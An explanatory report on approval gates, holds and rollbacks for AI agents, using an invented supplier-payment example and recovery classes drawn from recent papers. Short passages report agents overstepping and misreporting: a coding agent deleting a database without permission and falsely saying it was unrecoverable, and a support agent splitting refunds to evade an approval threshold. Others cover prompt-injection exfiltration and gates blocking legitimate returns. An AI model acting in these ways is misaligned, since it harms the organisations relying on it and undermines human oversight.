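# Human approval gates for AI-assisted decisions in organisations: holds, rollbacks and their costs

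## What an approval gate does when it holds or reverses a decision

An approval gate is a control on the actions an AI system proposes. It lets an action run, holds it for a person to review, or reverses it afterwards. Organisations put these gates around AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can use other software on their own to pay invoices, delete files, send messages and change customers' records. An agent with access to a payments system can send money to the wrong account before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's bad draft does little harm until somebody uses it.

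Gates of this kind are already common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. The best-known products in their sample are coding assistants, and the count doesn't measure how many errors approval stops.

The parts of the gate are older than AI agents. Finance departments have long split a payment between a "maker", who enters it, and a "checker", who approves it, so that one person's mistake or fraud is not enough to move money. The distinction between a false alarm and a miss comes from research on alarms, much of which grew out of studies of radar operators. Researchers also observed that, with any given detector, reducing one increases the other. Reversal comes from databases, which log their changes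 so that they can return to an earlier state after a failure. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed safety design for agents, borrows this idea by saving a copy of a file or record before an agent overwrites or deletes it. When a job runs across several systems and no single log covers them all, engineers use a "saga", in which they break the job into smaller transactions and pair each with another that offsets it.

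### One payment, from proposal to possible rollback

In an invented example, a company's AI agent reads suppliers' invoices and prepares 1,000 payments a day. Ten of them are wrong, for instance because the agent processed an invoice twice or copied a bank account number that a fraudster planted in an email. Each wrong payment costs the company $2,000 if it recovers nothing, so without a gate the company risks losing $20,000 a day.

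One of the ten is an invoice for $2,000 from a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The agent proposes the payment by filling in the payee, amount, account and invoice number, but no money has moved yet.

The proposal then goes to the screen, which is the set of rules or the model that scores proposed actions and chooses which ones to hold. The score estimates how likely the payment is to be wrong. The company can read it as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that about 5% of the payments that score 5%, for example, turn out to be wrong. Fixed rules can do some of the screening. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample policy in which a rule alone escalates any payment above a set amount, while a rule and a language model both check commands that would destroy files.

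If the score is above the hold threshold, the screen holds the payment. A hold stops an action from taking effect until someone with authority decides; a release lets the action run, with or without a hold first. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On an average day, the company's screen flags 8 of the 10 wrong payments and 5% of the 990 correct ones, or 49.5. So about 58 payments wait, and only about one in seven of those is wrong.

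The invoice with the new bank details is among the 58. The gate sends it to a person allowed to decide on $2,000 under the company's authority map, which records who may approve, hold, release and reverse each kind of decision, and up to what limit. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes how the software handles this wait. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, gives the application a saved state of the run, receives an approval or a rejection, and continues the same run from the saved state. The reviewer may phone the supplier, discover the fraud and reject the payment. Reviewers' detection rate is the share of wrong payments put before them that they stop, and it is not guaranteed to be close to 100%.

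When a reviewer approves a payment, the instruction goes to the bank. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this point "action commit" and treats it as the last moment when a system can stop an action without having to compensate for it later. The gate therefore has to sit directly in front of the payment software. A developer can easily misplace it in OpenAI's toolkit, where input checks run only on the first agent in a chain and output checks run only on the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

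After execution, the company monitors the payment by matching bank statements against orders, and the real supplier eventually asks where its money is. The company can then begin a rollback, which is any attempt to reverse an action that has already taken effect. A rollback can take the form of restoration or compensation. Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before, as when the company puts the supplier's old bank details back into its own records. Compensation produces an acceptable but different state. A refund is compensation because it cannot undo the weeks in which the supplier went unpaid. The recovery share is the fraction of the loss that rollback recovers, so if $1,000 of the $2,000 returns, the recovery share is one half.

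*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends working all this out before deployment and describing "undo" by its consequences. For instance, cancelling an agent's command does nothing about data that someone has already copied. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into classes by how far they can be undone. It also argues that having an undo command does not by itself justify letting an agent act alone.

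### Four errors and who bears them

A false hold is a hold on a correct payment. In the example there are about 50 a day. The supplier waits for its money, and a reviewer spends time checking a correct invoice. The company may also lose an early-payment discount or owe a late fee.

A missed error is a wrong payment that the gate releases. Each day the screen passes two wrong payments that no reviewer sees, so better reviewers would not catch them. Reviewers may also approve some of the eight wrong payments that the screen flags. In both cases the company bears the loss, and if the money went to a fraudster, the real supplier is still unpaid.

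*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the central trade-off of an approval gate as how cautious to make it, since an overly cautious gate blocks safe actions and frustrates users, while a lax one allows dangerous actions. A gate that can also reverse decisions adds a second trade-off.

A false rollback is the reversal of a correct payment. It mostly harms the supplier, who may have used the money to pay wages or shipped goods because it had been paid. The supplier will also find it hard to object because it can't see the company's systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving every action an identifier that an outsider can cite in a complaint, along with a named reviewer and a stated set of remedies, so that a customer can get a record corrected without access to an employee's agent console.

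Failure to roll back in time is the opposite mistake. The company could have recovered a wrong payment but acts only after the recipient has emptied the account. It loses the same $2,000 as it would from a missed error with no recovery. The remedy is different, though, because a more accurate screen can't recover a payment that has already gone, while faster monitoring and someone on duty with the power to reverse payments might. But a company that reverses payments at the first suspicion will also reverse more correct ones.

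The cost of a missed error appears in the company's own accounts, but much of the cost of false holds and false rollbacks appears in its suppliers' accounts, where the people who tune the gate are unlikely to look. An organisation that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to hold and reverse too many decisions.

### Three arrangements

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common patterns of human oversight: approval before each potentially consequential action, escalation only on particular risk signals, and review after the agent has acted. At the payment company, reviewers' working days would differ greatly under each pattern. The figures below assume that reviewers stop every wrong payment they see, or spot it if it has already been made, and that under the third pattern they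 check every payment.

| Arrangement | Payments reviewed per day | Correct payments that wait | Wrong payments that take effect | Loss before any recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every payment | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | $0 |
| Holds only on warning signs | about 58 | about 50 | 2 | $4,000 |
| Review after payment | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | $20,000 |

The case for requiring approval before every action is the simplest. It does not depend on a screen, so it covers errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, and no payment takes effect until a person has had the chance to stop it. This suits actions that are hard to reverse. Tallam includes executed bank transfers among these and requires approval for each one, as a software version of the maker-checker control. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), another design for companies, reserves human approval for sensitive, irreversible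 or high-impact actions, such as high-value financial transactions. The zero in the table may not hold in practice, however. Even at one minute each, 1,000 reviews take almost 17 hours of work a day, and 99% of them end in approval. Wang and colleagues rate approval during operation as the strongest guarantee available but also the heaviest burden on users, who start to click through the prompts.

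Holding only the payments that show warning signs cuts reviewing to about an hour a day at the same pace, and a reviewer who expects one wrong payment in seven has more reason to look closely than one who expects one in a hundred. However, the company's screen finds only 80% of the wrong payments, so these holds can stop at most 80%. The results also depend heavily on how a designer writes the triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates an action if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. It lists purchases among irreversible actions, so a company that applied the rule literally to supplier payments would hold all 1,000 of them and return to requiring approval before every action.

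Triggers can also be tied to the wrong thing. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for refunds above a certain sum and reaches the same result by issuing several small credits. The proposed fix is to attach approval to the power being used, in this case the power to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. A designer also has to decide what happens to cases that no rule covers. Huang and Zhou's gate first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The payment company's screen instead releases anything that does not look suspicious. Huang and Zhou's default is safer against novel errors but holds more cases.

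Reviewing an action after it happens causes no delay and lets reviewers judge a result, which is often easier than judging a proposal. This is sensible for a coding agent that edits files in its own folder, because restoring an earlier copy undoes any mistakes. It works poorly for payments unless the recovery share is high, because all ten wrong payments leave the company before anyone reviews them.

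One system can mix the three. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows. In its "approve" mode, the agent reads logs and edits files in the user's project directories freely, but it needs confirmation to change files elsewhere or to submit any workflow. The developers refined these exemptions while using the system. They kept the confirmation requirement for the rest of the home directory because an agent that could write there without it might change its own permission settings. The payment company could similarly hold the 58 flagged payments and check a sample of the released ones afterwards to look for the two that the screen missed.

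### What agent frameworks call the gate's actions

Software for building agents has no standard vocabulary for holding or reversing a decision. The fullest list, Tallam's, replaces the usual choice of "allow" or "deny" with six types of intervention.

| Intervention | What happens | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition resolves or a time limit runs out | The payment waits while the gate rechecks the agent's permissions |
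| Escalate | The decision goes to a higher authority, usually a person | A finance manager decides on the new bank details |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | The agent may pay only accounts it has paid before |
| Modify | The gate rewrites the action before it runs | The gate corrects the amount to match the order |
| Defer | The action waits for a later condition, with a deadline | The payment waits until the warehouse confirms delivery |
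| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier checkpoint and compensates for what it has done | The company requests the money back and reopens the invoice |

One intervention can follow another. For example, a manager who receives an escalation may respond by narrowing the agent's permissions. Tallam argues that the six cover every intervention a company would need, but offers no formal proof and has tested the core of the decision software without a live agent. None of the six guarantees that a person will make the decision. Even "escalate" can send it to an agent with more authority or to an external workflow, so a company that wants a person to decide has to name a person as the recipient. A deferred payment can go ahead once its condition is met, and a paused one resumes when its time limit expires, even if nobody has looked at it.

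Commercial toolkits mainly define how a reviewer can reply. LangChain's software for building agents offers four replies to a held action: approve it, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond in place of the tool. "Respond" is for questions the agent asks a person. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the agent receives the message as a successful result. If a reviewer typed "do not pay this" as a response, the agent could carry on as though the supplier had been paid.

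An approval gate also needs a rule for when nobody responds. UPA gives an approval request three outcomes (approved, rejected, timed out) and lets the organisation choose whether a timeout ends the action or leaves it on hold. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives an example in which an expense claim waits up to seven days and then goes to a manager or fails. A companion example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning they should block the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

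Automatic checks do not always block an action by default when they fail. Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, attach their own checks to the agent's actions. On most events, if a check crashes, times out or can't run because of a mistyped file path, the action can still go ahead unless the user has set failures to block it.

LangChain documents a subtler failure. Users can set its software to hold only actions that meet a condition, but the software tests that condition again when the agent resumes after the hold. If the action no longer meets the condition, it runs even if the reviewer rejected it. A company whose screen recalculated its score from fresher supplier data could therefore pay an invoice that its reviewer had refused. The company can avoid this by storing the original score with the held payment and using it when the agent resumes.

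## Sorting decisions by whether they can be undone

How much an action needs a hold depends partly on whether the company could undo it. Suppose the supplier with the new bank details will confirm them tomorrow. If the company could get every dollar back, it would lose little by paying today and reversing the payment tomorrow if the details were wrong. If it couldn't, the supplier's answer would come too late to use. A hold delays the payment but keeps the choice open. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital work that resists automation, traces this idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain.

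Building a gate therefore starts with listing every action the agent can propose and working out what recovery from each would take. The payment company's list would include reading an invoice, editing a supplier's record, submitting a payment and emailing a supplier. It should also include actions that the agent's passwords allow but nobody expects it to take. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) ask institutions to write down which kinds of action are permitted and which are prohibited, and check them against the agent's actual access rights. They add that several agents can do together what none can do alone, for instance when one retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it.

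### Five classes of recovery

*Can You Undo It?*, by Waghmare and Sufi, defines classes from R0 to R4 and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Reading an invoice | Run without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Changing a supplier's phone number in the company's own records | Run, then notify someone |
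| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a hotel room that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or open-ended effort | Removing an employee's access to the company's systems | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Sending the customer list to another firm | Never run without explicit authorisation |

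R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. The third condition is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A change to a supplier's bank details can meet all three conditions at first but no longer meet them later the same day. The agent can restore the old account number as long as the company hasn't used the new one. If only an administrator may restore it, the change is R3 even though the log contains the old number. Once the company has paid money into the new account, restoring the old number corrects the record but doesn't return the payment.

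Two of the scheme's defaults are deliberately cautious. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and any action the software doesn't recognise is R4. A company can lower an action's class by saving a copy first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. Otherwise, the original class applies. Saving a copy of a file doesn't lower the class of a payment or disclosure made alongside the edit. Each class is based on the action working as requested, so an R1 label doesn't protect against a malfunctioning tool.

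### Why a tool's name does not settle its class

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions in other software, with arguments such as a recipient or an amount. The same tool can belong to different classes depending on those arguments. A database tool, for example, can read records or delete them. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even a query beginning with "SELECT", the usual word for reading data, can trigger functions that change it, so looking for a safe-sounding command is not enough.

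Whether an action can be undone also depends on who receives it. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, rated the tools in a simulated office by their effects. A calendar event that only the user can see is reversible and private, but if the agent invites an outside guest, the same tool sends a message to another party. The company can delete the event afterwards, but the guest has already read the invitation.

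Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the surrounding system. Adding text to a file counts as irreversible in Owiredu-Ashley's table because the simulated drive keeps no old versions, but the same edit would be reversible on a drive that keeps them. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts, reopening the tabs restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and restored nothing from a rich-text editor in any of the three. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on what happens afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, Git and databases showed that returning to an earlier state can erase work a colleague has done in the meantime.

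A useful list therefore needs more specific entries than "edit supplier record". The payment company would list phone numbers and bank accounts separately, and state for each where the old value is stored, who can restore it and which event would make restoration impossible.

### How far people and labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the 203 that have effects, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 49 restorable or compensable. If those labels are roughly right, letting a tool run and fixing any problems later is a sensible policy for about a quarter of the tools that change anything. But the count doesn't weight tools by how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared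 with AI assistance.

Tool makers already publish some of this information. MCP lets them attach hints about whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 differed from the class in the registry. The class from the hints was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had hints that translate to "no effect".

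If a company requires approval from R2 upwards, its choice of labels would affect how it treats 61 tools. Using the hints instead of the registry's labels would release 20 tools that would otherwise be held, and hold 41 that would otherwise be released. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, because no combination of hints translates to R2, so the labels must differ for all 13 comparable R2 tools. Nobody has independently verified either set of labels, so the comparison also can't show which is right.

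The paper's own check gives little reassurance about the registry's labels. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The disagreement was greatest in R1, where he kept only one of 31 labels and moved the rest to higher classes. This is a serious problem for a gate, because R1 is the highest class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking. By contrast, he kept 30 of the 34 irreversible labels he reviewed.

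Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might notice a change or who would carry out the recovery. A company can reduce this problem by giving two people the same written assumptions and having them classify its actions separately before they compare answers.

### What the classes change in practice

To see how such a gate would affect approvals, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public test suites and calculated whether the gate would have asked for approval of each action. They did not run the agents again. One suite, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. The other, τ²-bench, has agents serve simulated customers.

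The gate keeps track of the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every later action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The paper compares this with a simpler rule that requires approval for every write but not for reads. Attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the success could be traced to a particular action. The session-aware gate would have required approval for all 29 of these actions, and the read/write rule for 18.

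The gate caught all 11 extra cases because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable, because an agent can put stolen text into the web address it requests, and whoever runs the site will receive it. But when web visits were counted as ordinary reads, the gate's total fell to 18, the same as the simpler rule's. A read/write rule that also stopped unapproved web requests would presumably have caught the same 11, so the result is better evidence for watching web access than for having five classes.

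The extra protection appears to add few requests overall. Across 1,209 ordinary runs with no attack, the session-aware gate would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the read/write rule. In workplace-chat tasks, where all 11 extra cases occurred, requests rose from 34 to 47 over 21 ordinary runs. A small fall in email and calendar tasks offset part of that increase. Both rules would have interrupted most of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded. Only 119 would have finished without a request under the session-aware gate, and 118 under the read/write rule.

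Nobody answered these hypothetical requests, so the replay can't show that a reviewer would have refused the attacks or that ordinary tasks would still have succeeded after the delays. It covers one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the authors couldn't link to an action. It also doesn't test the registry's labels, because the agents used different tools, which the authors had to classify for the replay.

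### Scores and ratios instead of classes

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score from 0 to 1. Their software takes a proposed action and searches a hand-written table for later actions that would undo it. It checks those against the current state of the system and assembles a possible recovery sequence. Each step then gets a score:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the table author's confidence in the entry.
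- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what remains afterwards, such as a cancellation fee.
- An effect that uses something up for good, or that reaches an outside party, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent orders office chairs that the company can cancel for a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, cancellation scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. Correcting the company's own stock record scores 1, so the sequence scores 0.855 and the order goes ahead. If the plan also includes an email to an outside party, the score drops to 0.

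Taking the minimum follows the same logic as Waghmare and Sufi's rule that the worst effect decides the class. In practice, the two approaches differ on compensable actions, which can pass POLAR's cut-off automatically but need approval or a budget under the R0–R4 policy. The score is also less precise than it looks, because the weights are the table author's judgements. A score of 0.855 does not mean that recovery works 85.5% of the time, and small changes in the cut-off can matter a great deal. Among logged decisions in airline tasks for which the search found any recovery path, 36.6% had one that scored at least 0.80, but only 17.6% had one at or above 0.85.

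Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task reward, a measure of whether the agent completed the job properly, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. It rose from 0.351 to 0.462 for one small model on airline tasks, but fell from 0.455 to 0.213 for a larger model in retail. In retail the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for.

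An additional test casts doubt on the airline gains. A version that accepted only exact inverses refused almost every change, because the airline table contains none. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests, so searching for a recovery path may have added nothing to simply refusing. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless. The results also come from a version that refuses outright, whereas an approval gate would send a doubtful return to a person. Another version asks the user to confirm, but the paper omits its comparative results because the records conflicted.

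*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) deals with a different problem, users who change their instructions while the agent is working. It sorts the agent's actions into four classes: "idempotent" (here meaning read-only), reversible, compensable and irreversible. Its reversibility ratio is the share of a task's available tools that only read or whose effects the agent can exactly undo. An agent that can read invoices, edit internal records, submit payments and send emails has a ratio of 0.5, because only the first two count.

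The ratio helps a designer compare two ways of setting up a task, but not decide which actions a gate should hold, because it stays at 0.5 whether the agent submits one payment or 1,000, and whether each is for $20 or $200,000. A gate's designer can make more use of the argument that a better model can't remove the consequences of an action already taken, but better tools and a better order of work can. For example, a company could add a cancellation function or have the agent finish all its checks before it sends anything.

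Zhai and colleagues also tested a rule for revising work partway through. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes the work from there and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs of several methods with simulated tools, this rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Result quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

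The schemes can classify the same email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class intentional delivery of content to outsiders as R4. Each classification suits a different mistake, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo sending a confidential contract to a competitor.

### Reversible actions can still do serious harm

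An approval gate based only on reversibility would hold some harmless actions more readily than harmful ones. A benefits office can restore a suspended claim in seconds and pay what it owes, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment. An email that sends the canteen menu to the wrong company cannot be recalled, but it harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi accept this point and present their classes as a supplement to severity ratings.

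Several other designs also consider both reversibility and impact, but how they combine the two affects which actions are held. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent should act, ask or refuse. Among other grounds, it asks a person when an action is both irreversible and high-impact. On that ground alone, an agent could suspend a benefit without asking, because the office can pay the arrears later. Changing "and" to "or" would hold the suspension, but it would also hold the menu. Huang and Zhou rate reversibility and impact separately and warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are burdensome to maintain.

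*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, also lists severity and reversibility separately, but it calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". This argument is persuasive when the organisation that makes the error pays the cost and can afford it. It is much weaker when a benefits office's error causes a claimant to miss rent, because the office does not pay that cost or see it.

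Owiredu-Ashley instead combines the two in a single scale from L0 to L6. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means a control blocked the attempt. A completed action that affects only the user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if it isn't. An effect on another party or on shared data is L4, granting someone new access is L5, and a chain of increasingly serious actions is L6. The scale reflects who is affected, which reversibility alone does not, but it leaves out amounts. Misdirected payments of $20 and $2 million would both be L4. The payment company therefore needs its own severity scale, measured in dollars for its losses and in something like weeks without income for the people it affects.

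An organisation that rates actions for both severity and reversibility can use a simple policy. It holds every action above a certain severity, even if the action is easy to reverse, and releases those that could do almost no harm. In between, it holds only the actions that are hard to reverse.

### Six decisions

The table applies the R0–R4 definitions to six decisions that organisations might let an AI system propose. The ratings are judgements based on those definitions and would change with an organisation's contracts and legal duties. They follow Waghmare and Sufi's convention that a notice accompanying a decision does not by itself make the decision R4. Without that convention, almost any decision that someone outside hears about would be R4, and a price change would get the same rating as a data leak.

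| Decision | What the organisation can put right | What it can't | Class once in effect | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | Some or all of the money, if the bank or recipient cooperates | The time the right supplier went unpaid | R3, or R2 if a regular supplier has agreed to credit overpayments | $2,000 in the running example, and more for larger invoices |
| Price change | The old price, and refunds for overcharged customers | Customers who saw a high price and left | R1 until a customer sees it, then usually R2 | Small per order, large if thousands of people order first |
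| Job rejection | The application, while the job is open | An offer the applicant accepted elsewhere | R3 while the job is open, R4 once someone else has it | Serious for the applicant, almost invisible to the employer |
| Dismissal | The job and lost pay, if the employee agrees to return | Damage to the person's reputation and home life | R3 | Severe |
| Benefit suspension | The claim and the missed payments | Rent, food or medicine the claimant went without | R2 if staff can restore and repay it themselves, R3 if the claimant must appeal | Severe for anyone without savings |
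| Data sent outside | Future access, if the organisation controls it | Anything the recipient has read or copied | R4 | Trivial to severe, depending on the data |

Price changes and benefit suspensions can both be R2, but they differ in the severity column, so few people would want the same gate for them. A retailer might let an agent change prices within a narrow range and review the results each evening, whereas a benefits office should have a person look at each suspension before it takes effect.

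The class also depends on when the organisation catches the mistake. All six decisions begin as a draft or an entry in the organisation's own system, where staff can usually restore the earlier state exactly. A decision becomes harder to undo once the bank receives the instruction or the applicant opens the letter. An employer can therefore let an agent sort applications and draft rejections freely, and put the hold on sending them. This hold makes applicants wait longer for an answer. Hsu and colleagues class placing a hold on a customer's money as only partially reversible, so an organisation should include holds in its list of actions.

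## Building rollback inside the organisation's own systems

An organisation can restore an earlier state only if it prepared to do so before the agent acted. The methods for this, most of which come from databases, work best when a mistake affects a single system and nobody has changed anything there since.

### Snapshots and transaction logs

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, such as every supplier record at midnight. If the agent corrupts those records at 10:00, staff can load the midnight copy without first finding out what went wrong, but they also lose every correct change made since midnight.

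A transaction log lists each change separately, with the old value, the new value and the time. The company can use it to undo the agent's changes and leave everyone else's alone. The company has to start with the latest change and work backwards. Suppose the agent changed a supplier's account number from A to B and then from B to C. Undoing the second change restores B, and undoing the first then restores A. In the opposite order, the company would restore A and then B, leaving the wrong account number in the record.

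Databases can also group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A single command can cancel the transaction until the database commits it, but the commit may come sooner than a designer expects. In tests for *Can You Undo It?*, a database tool for agents committed each update before it returned a result, so a later cancel command had no effect. Recovery worked only with a saved copy of the old value.

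A gate can store a proposed change as a draft during a hold and open the transaction only after the reviewer approves. This avoids keeping a transaction open throughout the hold, which may last for hours. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long transactions can slow a system severely.

Snapshots reversed one of the best-known agent mistakes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent told him he couldn't restore it. However, Replit had checkpoints, so the deletion was reversible. A Replit spokesperson said the agent had hallucinated the answer and that the company now makes it search Replit's documentation first.

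If an agent wrongly says that deleted data cannot be recovered, an organisation that believes it might spend days rebuilding data it still has. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a gate that relied on an agent's false claim that a deletion was reversible might allow a permanent deletion. The gate should therefore use the organisation's own list of actions to determine which ones are reversible. The organisation should also store its backups where the agent has no access, since an agent that can delete a database may be able to delete the copies too.

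Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that organisations should let agents plan and coordinate work but use ordinary scripts for critical tasks such as updating a database. A script runs the same known steps each time and can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact inverse of the change.

### Keeping the work that came later

Waghmare and Sufi tested when restoring an old copy of a file destroys a colleague's later work. They saved a text file, applied an agent's edit, and in some cases added a later edit by someone else. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. Each result in the table was the same in all four tests.

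| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original file returns | Original file returns | Original file returns |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit is lost | Nothing happens, and a person must decide | Agent's edit goes, later edit stays |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit is lost | Nothing happens, and a person must decide | Nothing happens, and a person must decide |

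In all eight tests that included later work, restoring the whole file erased that work. A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. Changes from the original to the agent's version are the agent's work, and changes from the agent's version to the current one are the colleague's. The software can remove the agent's changes and keep the colleague's if they are in separate places, but it stops if they overlap.

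The four tests behind each result used the same situation with different characters and line endings, so they don't show how often recovery would work in an office. The edits also came one after another, and no test covered a colleague saving a change during the restoration.

Rollback in Git, the version-control program that many programmers use, sometimes removed the wrong commit. A commit is a saved set of changes, and the usual way to undo the latest one is to step back by one. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had committed something afterwards, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. A check that stopped the rollback unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines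 of work. Undoing it restored the files but not the markers that show a merge is in progress.

The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. Deleting a table that the agent had created usually returned the database to its earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row too, and the database then matched its starting state exactly. A recovery test that only compares the database before the agent's change and after the rollback would pass in this case, so the test also has to check that later work has survived.

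Waghmare and Sufi found that a conditional reverse update is a simple safeguard for single values. The payment company could use an instruction such as "change the account number back to A, but only if it is still B". In the tests, this update restored the old value if nobody had changed the row since, and it left changes to other rows alone. If someone had changed the same row again, the update did nothing and the newer value remained.

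### A four-step order that fails at the end

A job that also involves a warehouse and a bank needs a saga, a method the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. Each step *T* commits separately. If the fourth step fails, compensating steps *C* undo the first three in reverse order, so the full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Suppose the payment company's agent orders office chairs for $2,000. The supplier requires a $500 deposit and charges $50 to cancel. The agent completes three steps, but the warehouse has no room for the delivery.

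| Step | What the agent does | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves $2,000 of the office budget | Releases the reservation | Two ledger entries, and perhaps another team's purchase that failed for lack of budget |
| 2 | Sends the order to the supplier | Cancels the order | A cancelled order on file and a $50 fee |
| 3 | Pays the $500 deposit | Asks for a refund | $500 missing until the refund arrives, or permanently if it doesn't |
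| 4 | Tries to book a delivery slot | None, because the booking failed | Nothing |

Even if the whole deposit comes back, the company has lost $50 and still has no chairs. The sequence of compensation also matters. The company requests the refund while the order is still open, so that the supplier can match the two, and releases the budget last, so that no other team spends money that hasn't returned.

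The last row assumes that the booking failed. If the warehouse's system didn't respond, it may still have made the booking, so the company has to check before it treats the step as undone. If the agent had tried to book the warehouse first, the job would have stopped before it cost anything. Designers can often avoid a rollback by putting the steps most likely to fail first and those hardest to undo last.

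Sagas let other people see a half-finished job. While the agent is working, the budget shows $2,000 less and the supplier may start making chairs. Another method, two-phase commit, requires every system to confirm that it can do its part before any of them does it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, rejected two-phase commit for agents because it needs more coordination and can leave an agent stuck waiting for the others. It would also need the supplier and the bank to take part.

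### Restoring the agent does not reverse what it did

Agent software also saves checkpoints of the agent, including its conversation and the results of earlier steps, so that it can recover from crashes and continue after a hold. Loading a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but has no effect on a payment instruction that the bank has already received. If the checkpoint was saved before the payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again.

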